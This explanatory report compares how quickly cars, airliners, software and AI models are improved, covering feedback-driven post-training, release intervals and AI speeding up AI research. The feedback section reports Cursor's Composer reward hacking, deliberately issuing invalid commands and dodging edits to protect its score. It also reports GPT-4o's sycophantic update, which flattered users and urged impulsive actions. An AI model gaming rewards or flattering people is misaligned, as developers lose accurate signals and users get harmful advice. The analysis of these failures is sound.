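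The next step is certification. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, while in the European Union an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before it can be sold. Under either system, a change to the structure may require new crash tests, even if its only purpose is to save weight.

Even after sales begin, most people still drive older cars. If owners replace one-fifteenth of all cars each year, and every new car has an improved part, only a third of the cars on the road will have it after five years. A manufacturer can fit the new part to older cars, but as the air-bag recalls showed, finding the owners and getting them to a dealer can take years.

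### How much of the delay is organisation?

Japanese projects in the 1987 study took 43 months on average, compared with 62 in the United States and 63 in Europe. Part of the gap arose because the cars differed and because Japanese carmakers left more of the engineering to suppliers. After adjusting for these differences, Clark and colleagues still found that Japanese projects were about a year faster.

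Among the car projects with data on staffing, those with more engineers tended to take longer, even after adjustment for the type of car and the scope of the work. American projects involved an average of 903 engineers and technical staff, compared with 485 in Japan. The larger group contains about 3.5 times as many possible pairs of people, so there is more to coordinate. Difficult projects may also attract more staff, but the result makes it less likely that carmakers were slow because they had too few people.

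American and European firms then narrowed the gap considerably by overlapping stages, using suppliers differently and changing how they managed projects, according to *Product Development Performance in the Auto Industry* (1995). These changes were organisational, and the firms still had to cut dies and crash-test cars.

Chinese makers of electric cars have since cut development times much further. McKinsey's *Racing to EV production* puts their development time at about 24 months, compared with up to 45 for mass-market manufacturers. World Auto Forum's *How China’s new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla in the dust* reports times as short as 18 months. It also cites the consultancy AlixPartners' finding that Chinese-brand electric and plug-in hybrid models on sale in China were 1.6 years old on average, compared with 5.4 years for foreign brands. Western firms have begun to respond. Renault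 developed its latest Twingo in 21 months and expected to need 16 for another small car, the Dacia Hipster, according to the technology site TechSpot.

| Cars | Months to develop | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, 1980s | 63 | Clark and colleagues |
| United States, 1980s | 62 | Clark and colleagues |
| Japan, 1980s | 43 | Clark and colleagues |
| Mass-market makers, recent | up to 45 | McKinsey |
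| Chinese electric-car makers, recent | about 24 | McKinsey |
| Renault Twingo | 21 | TechSpot |

The older and newer figures may not be exactly comparable. Clark and colleagues started counting when work on the concept began, and a company that starts counting when it approves a project will report a shorter time. The 1987 study also included only cars in which more than half the parts were new, and an electric car built on an existing chassis needs less new engineering than that.

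Extra spending on each project doesn't seem to explain the Chinese firms' speed. Zhang (2025), in *Chinese Carmakers’ New Operating Model Redefines Auto Industry, AlixPartners Says*, reports that they bring cars to market twice as fast with 40% to 50% less investment. Lower pay accounts for some of the saving. The industry has also had public money, and Transport Topics' *'China Speed' Is the Global Auto Industry's New Benchmark* estimates government support for electric vehicles at $230 billion or more since 2009. Support on that scale helps firms enter the market and survive low profits, but it doesn't by itself explain how their engineers finish sooner.

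Suppliers interviewed for AutoTechInsight's *The real meaning of China Speed* credit coordination. McKinsey's *Automotive product development* estimates that offering fewer models and using a smaller range of components takes one to three months off development. AlixPartners says its work with clients has identified ways to cut up to eight months from a typical five-year cycle by using AI in design and testing. That would be a reduction of up to about 13%, and the estimate comes from a firm that advises carmakers on such changes.

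Chinese carmakers may have saved some of this time by testing less. They launched a record 167 new models in 2025, and Caixin Global's *Chinese Automakers' Need for Speed Comes With a Price* (2026) links the rapid launches to more reliability problems and lower customer trust. From 2027, regulators will require at least 15,000 kilometres of reliability testing for electric and other new-energy vehicles. If reduced testing caused the reliability problems, part of the apparent gain in speed came from leaving customers to find faults that the firms would otherwise have found before launch.

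### An airliner with new engines

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how coupling can slow changes to a product where mistakes are especially dangerous. Boeing launched the aircraft in 2011 as an update that gave an existing airliner more efficient engines. Although much of the design already existed, Boeing didn't deliver the first one until May 2017, almost six years later.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and because the 737 sits close to the ground, Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. In some conditions, this made the nose more likely to rise, so Boeing added software that could push it down automatically. In its original design, the software relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. A change meant to save fuel had affected the position of the engines, the handling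 of the aircraft, the flight software and what pilots needed to know.

Regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. Boeing presented a software fix that month, but further testing uncovered more problems, and the US Federal Aviation Administration didn't clear the aircraft to fly again until November 2020. By then the required changes also covered cockpit alerts, wiring and pilot training. The software needed no new tooling, yet its revision took about 20 months, roughly as long as Renault needed to develop the Twingo.

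Machines take longer to change than software partly because their failures can be more dangerous. A company can release a chat model and correct errors as it finds them, but an aircraft maker has to find dangerous errors before passengers board. It would have to do so even if it could update the software on every aircraft overnight.

### Cars that change after they are sold

A modern car's software can be changed much faster than its hardware. In May 2018, the American testing organisation Consumer Reports declined to recommend Tesla's Model 3, partly because the car needed 152 feet to stop from 60 miles an hour. Tesla updated the software that controls the brakes over the air, without changing the brakes themselves. When Consumer Reports repeated the test later that month, the car stopped in 133 feet, about 12% less.

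Changes to the car's physical design came much more slowly. Tesla began delivering the Model 3 in July 2017 and introduced its first major restyling in September 2023. It revised individual parts in between, as many manufacturers do, but a revised part normally goes only into cars built afterward. The braking update, like a recall fixed by software, reached cars people already owned.

The patent estimates are consistent with this, with combustion engines improving by 14% a year and engine-control software by 176%, even though the engine field had about 70 times as many patents. Both go into the same product, so comparing them gives better evidence for the effect of cycle time than comparing cars with chat services. The evidence is still indirect, because the software also benefits from faster chips and citation patterns don't measure how much better an engine runs.

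A software update can only use equipment the car already has. Tesla could shorten the stopping distance because the brakes and tyres could do more than the first software allowed. Once the software uses them fully, further gains require better tyres, bigger brakes or a lighter car, and those changes go through the slower manufacturing cycle. Easy updates may also tempt a manufacturer to release a car before it is ready, in which case some of the improvement after sale is work that a more careful firm would have finished beforehand.

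### Software can be tightly coupled too

Large programs can be hard to change for much the same reason as machines. One section of code may depend on how another stores its data, and after years of additions, nobody may know all of these dependencies. Microsoft released Windows XP in 2001 and hoped to release its successor, Vista, within a few years. It restarted much of the work in 2004, and Vista didn't reach consumers until January 2007. The gap between the two releases was longer than the average car project in the 1987 study, even though Microsoft had no factory to retool.

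During the same period, Microsoft released monthly security updates for XP. The company could repair small faults in weeks, but redesigning the whole system took years. Software can therefore be changed quickly most reliably when engineers can isolate the change. Singh and colleagues suggest that modular design, which divides a program into parts with few connections between them, may explain why software fields improve so quickly. Programmers can divide their work this way more freely than engineers whose parts share heat, weight and power, but they don't always do so.

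Fast trials can make up for a great deal of coupling between a product's parts. In the model by McNerney and colleagues, a product with a coupling of 10 needed another 102,300 trials to halve its cost. That would take more than 8,000 years at one trial a month, but a little over three months at 1,000 automated trials a day. The advantage disappears if each trial needs a person to judge the result or a year of use to reveal it.

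Language models are an extreme case, because their weights don't divide neatly into parts with separate functions. Retraining a model to correct one kind of answer can change many others. Training works despite this because the software calculates how to adjust every weight, whereas a random search for better weights would make almost no progress. But because a correction can have such wide effects, developers then have to find out whether it has made the model worse somewhere they didn't test.

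## How does feedback improve an AI system, and when does it mislead?

Developers can improve a released model by recording how people respond to it, turning the responses into a score, and training the model to score higher. A company with enough users can repeat this several times a day. The method works when the score closely follows what users need, as it often does for computer code. When the score doesn't, training can raise it while making the model worse, as happened to ChatGPT in April 2025.

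### One revision from start to finish

Suppose users of a chat service complain that it gives long answers when they ask for short ones. The developer can correct this in post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company revised GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. Applied to the long answers, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Collect evidence of the fault, such as thumbs-down ratings, logs of people repeating a request, or automatic word counts.
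2. Turn the evidence into training material. Staff write examples of good short answers and define a *reward*, a number that is higher for better answers.
3. Post-train the model, starting from the weights that the main run produced. It first trains on the examples. Then, in *reinforcement learning*, it produces answers, software scores them, and the weights shift so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
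4. Evaluate the new version. Automatic tests check abilities such as mathematics and coding, safety tests can block the release, and experienced staff use the model to look for faults the tests miss.
5. Run an *A/B test*, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the developer compares their ratings and behaviour with those of other users.
6. Release the new version to everyone and watch for problems.

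OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one update. It released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

The computation itself can take far less time than that. According to the technical report on V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, the main run took about 2.66 million chip-hours and post-training about 5,000. On DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, that is 54 days for the main run and two and a half hours for post-training. Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, so the gap is probably smaller for current models.

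The table also includes timings from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit, and its Composer model carries out longer instructions.

| Step | Time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User reacts to a suggested edit | Within an hour | Composer |
| Release a version and collect responses to it | 1.5 to 2 hours | Tab |
| Post-training computation | 2.5 hours on 2,048 chips | DeepSeek-V3 |
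| Whole cycle, including automatic tests | About 5 hours | Composer |
| Release to all users | 2 days | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
| Monitoring before the company acted on a fault | 2 days | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
| Return to the previous version | About 24 hours | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
| New main training run, for comparison | 54 days on 2,048 chips | DeepSeek-V3 |

A developer can respond to an urgent fault by changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the software places before each conversation. This needs no training, but it can only change how the model uses the abilities it already has.

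### Release intervals in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic released 14 flagship models between 1 January and 22 September 2026, or one every 19 days, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 新智元. Segreto counted flagship releases from seven companies in *The Release Clock* and found that the average gap fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 days in the first half of 2026.

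These figures describe how often customers see something new, not how quickly one company revises one product. Segreto counted 23 releases in the first half of 2026, so the seven companies each released a model about every 55 days on average. 新智元 reports that Anthropic's average gap fell from 46 days in the first half of the year to 26 days in the second. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, gaps of 57 and 60 days. The shorter average therefore came at least partly from offering more kinds of model.

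When a company releases two models close together, the later one may not have benefited from experience with the earlier one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September, according to the newsletter Last Week in AI (2026). A week leaves little time to study users' reactions, revise the model and test it, so OpenAI probably developed the two in parallel.

More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* points out. Suppose a company's unreleased models improve steadily. If it releases one every six months, the public version is on average three months behind. Switching to monthly releases cuts the average delay to two weeks, so public models catch up by about two and a half months even though the company's research hasn't sped up.

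### What a short cycle is worth

If every cycle brings the same proportional gain, the yearly improvement is:

yearly factor = (1 + gain per cycle)^(cycles per year)

A product that gets 50% better every five years improves by a factor of 1.5^0.2, or about 1.08, each year. One that gets 5% better every month improves by a factor of 1.05^12, or about 1.80, each year. After five years, the first product is 1.5 times as good as at the start, and the second is nearly 19 times as good.

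| Gain per cycle | Length of cycle | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 years | 8% |
| 50% | 2 years | 22% |
| 5% | 2 months | 34% |
| 5% | 1 month | 80% |
| 0.1% | 5 hours | 476% |

The first two rows correspond roughly to a slow and a fast car redesign, though the 50% figure is only an illustration. The formula needs to be used with care because, in the last row, it implies that a team making barely detectable gains every five hours would improve its product almost sixfold in a year.

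That result requires every gain to last and to build on earlier ones, and both conditions can fail. If each monthly update brought a 5% gain but undid 3% of earlier progress, the yearly improvement would be 25% instead of 80%. Gains may also shrink as engineers fix the easiest faults. If the first month brought 5% and each later gain were a tenth smaller than the one before, the product would improve by 42% in the first year and never by more than 64% in total.

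Short cycles can explain only part of AI's pace. By Epoch AI's measure, the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. With six releases a year, the formula implies that each would have to deliver 53% more performance per dollar to match that fall, which is a very large gain.

Last Week in AI reports that Opus 5.5 was 40% cheaper to run than Opus 5. Six such cuts in a year would lower the price about 21-fold. But competition may account for part of the cut. In *What AI slowdown?*, Nolan (2026) describes a price war in which OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other.

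### Training on live responses

Cursor's code-completion model, Tab, has one of the best-documented fast feedback loops. Whenever a programmer types or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit and may show a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Each accepted or ignored suggestion becomes training data.

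Cursor wanted fewer distracting suggestions, so the model had to learn when to show nothing. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The expected reward for making a suggestion is positive only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Training for a higher reward therefore pushes the model towards staying silent when the chance is lower.

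The training software then has to work out which weights to change. It uses a result called the policy gradient theorem:

gradient of average reward = average of [*R* × ∇ log π(*a* | *s*)]

Here *s* is the state of the code, *a* is the suggestion shown, *R* is the reward for it, and π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the model gave it. The symbol ∇ stands for a list of how much a small increase in each weight would change the quantity after it. The software makes rewarded suggestions more likely and penalised ones less likely.

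The formula holds only if the suggestions came from the version of the model being trained. Once the weights change, the old responses no longer match the model, so Cursor has to release the new version to get new ones. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. According to Jackson and colleagues, most other developers train on fixed collections of data or paid ratings and release a new model every few months.

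The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. In the same situations, the new one would make 79 suggestions, and programmers would accept about 30 and reject 49, down from 70. So the number of useful suggestions hardly changed, and the main gain was fewer interruptions.

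Cursor later applied the method to Composer, whose tasks are longer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours in which the system collects billions of tokens from user interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, and runs automatic tests before releasing the new version. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%.

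These gains are modest for such a fast loop. Cursor doesn't say how many cycles they took, but if each five-hour cycle had improved the persistence of edits by even 0.1%, the loop would have produced the full 2.28% in under five days. The cycles are more like small steps in one long training process than a series of product improvements.

### Learning by using in aircraft

Airlines also learned from products in service, but over years instead of hours. Rosenberg, Thompson and Belsley (1978), in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, distinguished this "learning by using" from what factory workers learn while making a product.

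When airlines began using jet engines, the maintenance rules came from experience with piston engines, which needed frequent overhauls. Jets proved more reliable than expected, but airlines could lengthen the time between overhauls only in steps of 200 flying hours, and only after testing several engines. An engine that runs eight hours a day takes 25 days to accumulate another 200 hours, and flying more aircraft doesn't shorten that time.

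An engine's maintenance costs typically rose in its first year as unexpected faults appeared, then fell to about 30% of their initial level over a decade, a decline of about 11% a year. Maintenance made up roughly 30% of an aircraft's direct operating costs, and about half of it went on engines, so the saving came to about a tenth of direct operating costs. The cost of flying one seat one mile on the Boeing 707 fell by 8.7% a year from 1959 to 1964, although other changes may have contributed.

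Much of the improvement required no change to the engine. Airlines learned how long parts lasted, stopped taking sound engines apart, and reduced some inspections of the Boeing 707 from daily to weekly. Engineers also learned from experience which parts wore out first, so they could redesign them.

Some faults appeared only after long service. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, carried passengers from 1952 until metal fatigue in the fuselage destroyed two aircraft. In a quick satisfaction survey, passengers would have rated it highly because it was faster and more comfortable than its competitors.

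People also learn by using AI models, for example which tasks a model handles reliably and which answers to check. But when a new version comes out every two months, it may behave differently, and some of that knowledge becomes outdated. Airlines could keep an aircraft for ten years or more, which gave them time to use what they had learned.

### Raising the score without doing the work

Reinforcement learning increases whatever the reward measures. If a model can score well without doing the task, training may reinforce that behaviour, a problem known as *reward hacking*. Cursor found two cases in its Composer model.

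Composer issues commands that read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example couldn't lower its reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

In the other case, part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits. Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit, and the reward never removed that advantage. While monitoring the model, Cursor noticed that the share of responses containing edits had begun to fall sharply, and it changed the reward.

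Jackson and colleagues argue that such faults are easier to catch with live users than in simulated tasks, because a programmer who wanted an edit will notice if it is missing. This is plausible for code, but less plausible when users like the faulty behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of giving honest or useful answers. It flattered people, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be harmful, particularly because many people had started asking ChatGPT for personal advice.

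The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.95. If approval has a weight of *w* in the total reward, the scores are:

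- honest answer = 0.9(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.9 − 0.4*w*
- flattering answer = 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.95*w* = 0.6 + 0.35*w*

The honest answer scores higher than the flattering one as long as *w* is below 0.4. If *w* starts at 0.3 and three separate changes would each add 0.05, making any one of them alone leaves the honest answer ahead. Making all three raises *w* to 0.45, and training begins to favour flattery.

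OpenAI's checks before release mostly looked good. Its automatic tests didn't measure sycophancy, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. The A/B test could hardly have caught sycophancy, because it measured user approval, which the new reward had already trained the model to win. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the model.

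After two days of monitoring its GPT-4o update, OpenAI concluded on Sunday that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted five days, whereas many recalled cars are still unrepaired after a year. OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because it was easy to distribute changes, but for the same reason the update had reached every GPT-4o user within two days.

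In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and sometimes to add a trial with volunteers. These steps all make the feedback cycle more reliable, but most also make it longer.

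### Outcomes that arrive too late

A thumbs-up takes one click and records how an answer seemed to a user who has just read it. If the answer was wrong, the user may not find out until months later, and is then unlikely to go back and change the rating. A developer who trains on the ratings therefore gets plenty of evidence about tone and confidence, and much less about whether the advice worked.

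Code is unusually well suited to feedback because a program can run it and check the result within seconds. In medicine, it may take weeks to learn whether a diagnosis was right and years to learn whether a treatment worked. The result also depends on the patient's age, their other illnesses and whether they followed the advice. In law, software can check immediately whether a cited case exists, but a badly worded contract may cause no trouble until the parties have a dispute.

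If a company released a new version of its model every two months, a result that took five years to arrive would be about a model roughly 30 versions old. Collecting results from a million patients in parallel would make the result more precise, but it would still take five years.

Developers can instead reward something they can measure earlier, such as doctors' ratings of the answer. Doctors have long experience of being misled by such substitutes. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported in 1991, researchers studied two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats in people who had had heart attacks. Irregular heartbeats were a sign of danger, and doctors could measure them quickly. But over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

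Longer tasks may improve the feedback in some fields. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to work for hours before returning to the user, who will then judge a finished result instead of a single edit. These judgements would be fewer but more informative. The same trade-off applies in medicine and law, but feedback there takes too long to arrive for a five-hour or even a two-month cycle.

### What a model learns after release

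In ordinary use, a conversation doesn't change a model's weights. Suppose an employee corrects a chat model about her company's holiday policy. The correction becomes part of the text the model processes, so it can affect later answers in that conversation. If the service has a memory feature, the software can save a note and add it to her future conversations. A colleague who asks the same question will still get the original wrong answer.

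Web search works in a similar way. The software finds a page and adds its text to the conversation, so the model can answer questions about events after its training. These additions can make a service more useful without a new model, but they don't make the model itself more capable. They can also reinforce faults. OpenAI found that in some cases a user's stored memories made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

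The weights change only when the developer retrains the model and releases the result, even though Cursor does this so often that its models can appear to learn continuously. Tab also learns from a narrow reward based on whether programmers accept its suggestions, so it wouldn't learn that an accepted suggestion caused a security fault six months later unless someone found the fault and added it to the training data.

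### Does user data give a lasting advantage?

A company with many users can measure small improvements much sooner. Suppose it wants to know whether a new version has raised the acceptance rate from 30% to 30.3%. For a difference of twice its standard error, the number of suggestions needed for each version is:

*n* = 8*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

Here *p* is the acceptance rate and *d* is the difference. The answer is about 187,000 suggestions per version, or 373,000 in total. If Cursor showed a suggestion for one in twenty of its 400 million daily requests, it could collect all 373,000 in about half an hour. A competitor showing 10,000 suggestions a day would need more than five weeks. To detect a gain one-tenth as large, either company would need 100 times as much data.

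Cursor's products suggest that this matters commercially. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on the company's own coding benchmark, compared with 64.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 64.3% for GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. In a cost comparison, Composer 2.5 averaged $0.44 a task and Opus 4.7 averaged $4.14. Cursor achieved this without doing the main training run itself. It built Composer 2.5 on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the same one it used for Composer 2, according to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*.

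But it is unclear how much of this came from user data. Cursor also credits more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods, and a competitor could use all three without Cursor's users. The benchmark may also favour Composer, since Cursor designed it to resemble how people use its editor.

Other companies can copy the method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version in which an editor plug-in records a suggestion as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if ten seconds pass or the user edits something else. A company that copies the method still needs users to provide the feedback, but some competitors already have many, including the code-hosting company GitHub, which has released several updates to its own model for suggesting edits.

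User data also loses value as models change. Tab's training method needs responses to the current version, so a company can't get the full benefit from old ones. It has to keep its users, which seems to be difficult. In *The AI Colander*, Tunguz (2026), an investor who follows the industry closely, estimates that AI models retain from under 10% to about 40% of new customers after several months, compared with roughly 90% for business software. He also finds that the best model keeps first place for 41 days on average. These figures don't show whether companies with more user data stay ahead for longer.

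Few companies can observe as many users as Google. Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported in early September that Google's best model ranked tenth on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and that its next flagship was more than two months late. Google's many users and frequent releases of smaller models had not kept it in the lead. By late October, Artificial Analysis ranked a new Google model first, though only selected users could try it. A company's ranking can evidently change much faster than its stock of user data.

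The evidence for an advantage from user feedback is strongest in narrow products, such as code completion, where a user's next action shows whether the model helped. There is little evidence that the advantage lasts for general ability. A chat service may record far more interactions than the code editor Cursor, but most conversations end without showing whether the answer was right.

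## Does AI now speed up its own improvement?

AI probably does speed up its own improvement now, at least at Anthropic. METR estimated in November 2026 that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help with research accounted for most of the increase. It is much less certain that progress will keep accelerating by itself. A rough calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the feedback from AI to AI research is a little over half as strong as it would need to be for that to happen.

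### When the product helps with the research

An AI model can write the code for an experiment, run it and analyse the result, so a better model may help researchers build the next one sooner. This is a *research feedback loop*. Aircraft makers also improve with experience, but the aircraft they build don't help design later ones. On an ordinary learning curve, a factory with constant output takes longer each time to double its experience, so its progress slows. In a research feedback loop, each improvement can also increase how much research a company does in a month, which may offset that slowdown.

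Earlier technologies also had such loops. Engineers use computers to design computer chips, and toolmakers use machine tools to make machine tools. But in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort, so these loops were too weak to sustain progress without the added effort.

People use the term *recursive self-improvement* for anything from AI helping slightly with AI research to AI fully automating it. Cunningham and colleagues use a narrower term, *self-sustaining acceleration*, for progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay constant. Full automation wouldn't guarantee this, because each improvement could be much harder to find than the last. That possibility weakens the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably"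 lead to an intelligence explosion.

### The condition for acceleration

Suppose AI does all the research, compute stays constant, and software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research in a month. If the return to research is *r* (the doublings of efficiency from each doubling of cumulative effort), each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before, but the research also goes twice as fast, so:

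time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) / 2

If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much effort as the last, so even at twice the speed it takes twice as long. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much effort, so at twice the speed it takes 0.7 times as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Return to research (*r*) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
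|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

Progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1, so that each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of output. With an *r* of 2, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months. That is impossible, so *r* would eventually have to fall, but the software might improve enormously before then.

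When *r* is below 1, AI can still make research much faster than people could alone, but progress slows over the following years unless the company adds staff or compute. A company whose pace has just doubled could therefore be in any row of the table.

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast efficiency and research effort have grown. If both tripled every year, *r* would be 1. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, 2025) uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2. At 0.4, progress would slow sharply, with the second doubling of efficiency taking nearly three times as long as the first, while at 3.6 it would accelerate, with the second doubling taking about 60% as long. Past data are an imperfect guide because staff and compute grew together, whereas automation could multiply the labour without adding compute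 for experiments.

### Anthropic's faster pace

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models, which METR didn't test itself. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

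The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and METR said most of them fitted the data about equally well.

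When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but said that 1.3 or 3 times the old pace wouldn't have surprised them.

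METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had mattered more in late 2025. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI added about 0.7 and other factors about 0.2. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

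AI mostly helped people rather than replacing them. Models couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, although staff described early signs that they might soon.

Some readers thought the faster trend might be a single jump that came with Anthropic's Mythos models, which were introduced in 2026 and scored much higher than their predecessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump followed by the old pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. A forum user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that the data also fit a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one. If so, Anthropic is still accelerating, but by less than METR's main estimate.

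*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of posts by another forum user, raises an objection that is harder to answer. After METR published its study, nostalgebraist pointed out that OpenAI's rate of progress had also roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed no such acceleration until late 2025, so the company may simply have gained the same benefit from reasoning training a year later. The 1.4 estimate for all developers is consistent with this, because the industry's frontier had already sped up.

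METR's own account is compatible with that explanation for late 2025. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but outsiders can't check its reasons because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR said the redactions left readers relying on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

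The redactions also make it hard to judge how quickly the change happened. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

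Even if METR is right, the research feedback loop can't explain most of AI's rapid progress so far. The price of a given level of AI performance was already falling quickly in 2023 and 2024, before AI contributed much to research. The loop matters more for whether the pace will continue or increase.

### From double the pace to ten times the labour

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' own work much more than twofold. She works at METR but took no part in the study and didn't see the unredacted report.

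Her calculation begins with the two sources of better models, more training compute and better software. Since compute growth hasn't sped up, software has to supply all of the acceleration. If software normally contributes a share *s* of progress, then:

required speed-up in software progress = 1 + (*p* − 1)/*s*

Here *p* is the overall speed-up. To double the overall pace, software progress has to become three times as fast if software usually accounts for half of progress, and 2.5 times as fast if it accounts for two-thirds. Cotra gives the same range of about 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the overall speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

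Software research, in turn, needs both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, in a simple economic model called Cobb-Douglas:

software progress = constant × √(labour × experiment compute)

If only labour increases, it has to rise by the square of the required speed-up in software progress, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times as much because ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution must keep growing just to maintain the new pace. She says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

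Cotra compares this to each researcher having ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would probably help less, because they would have to coordinate their work and some steps have to happen in order.

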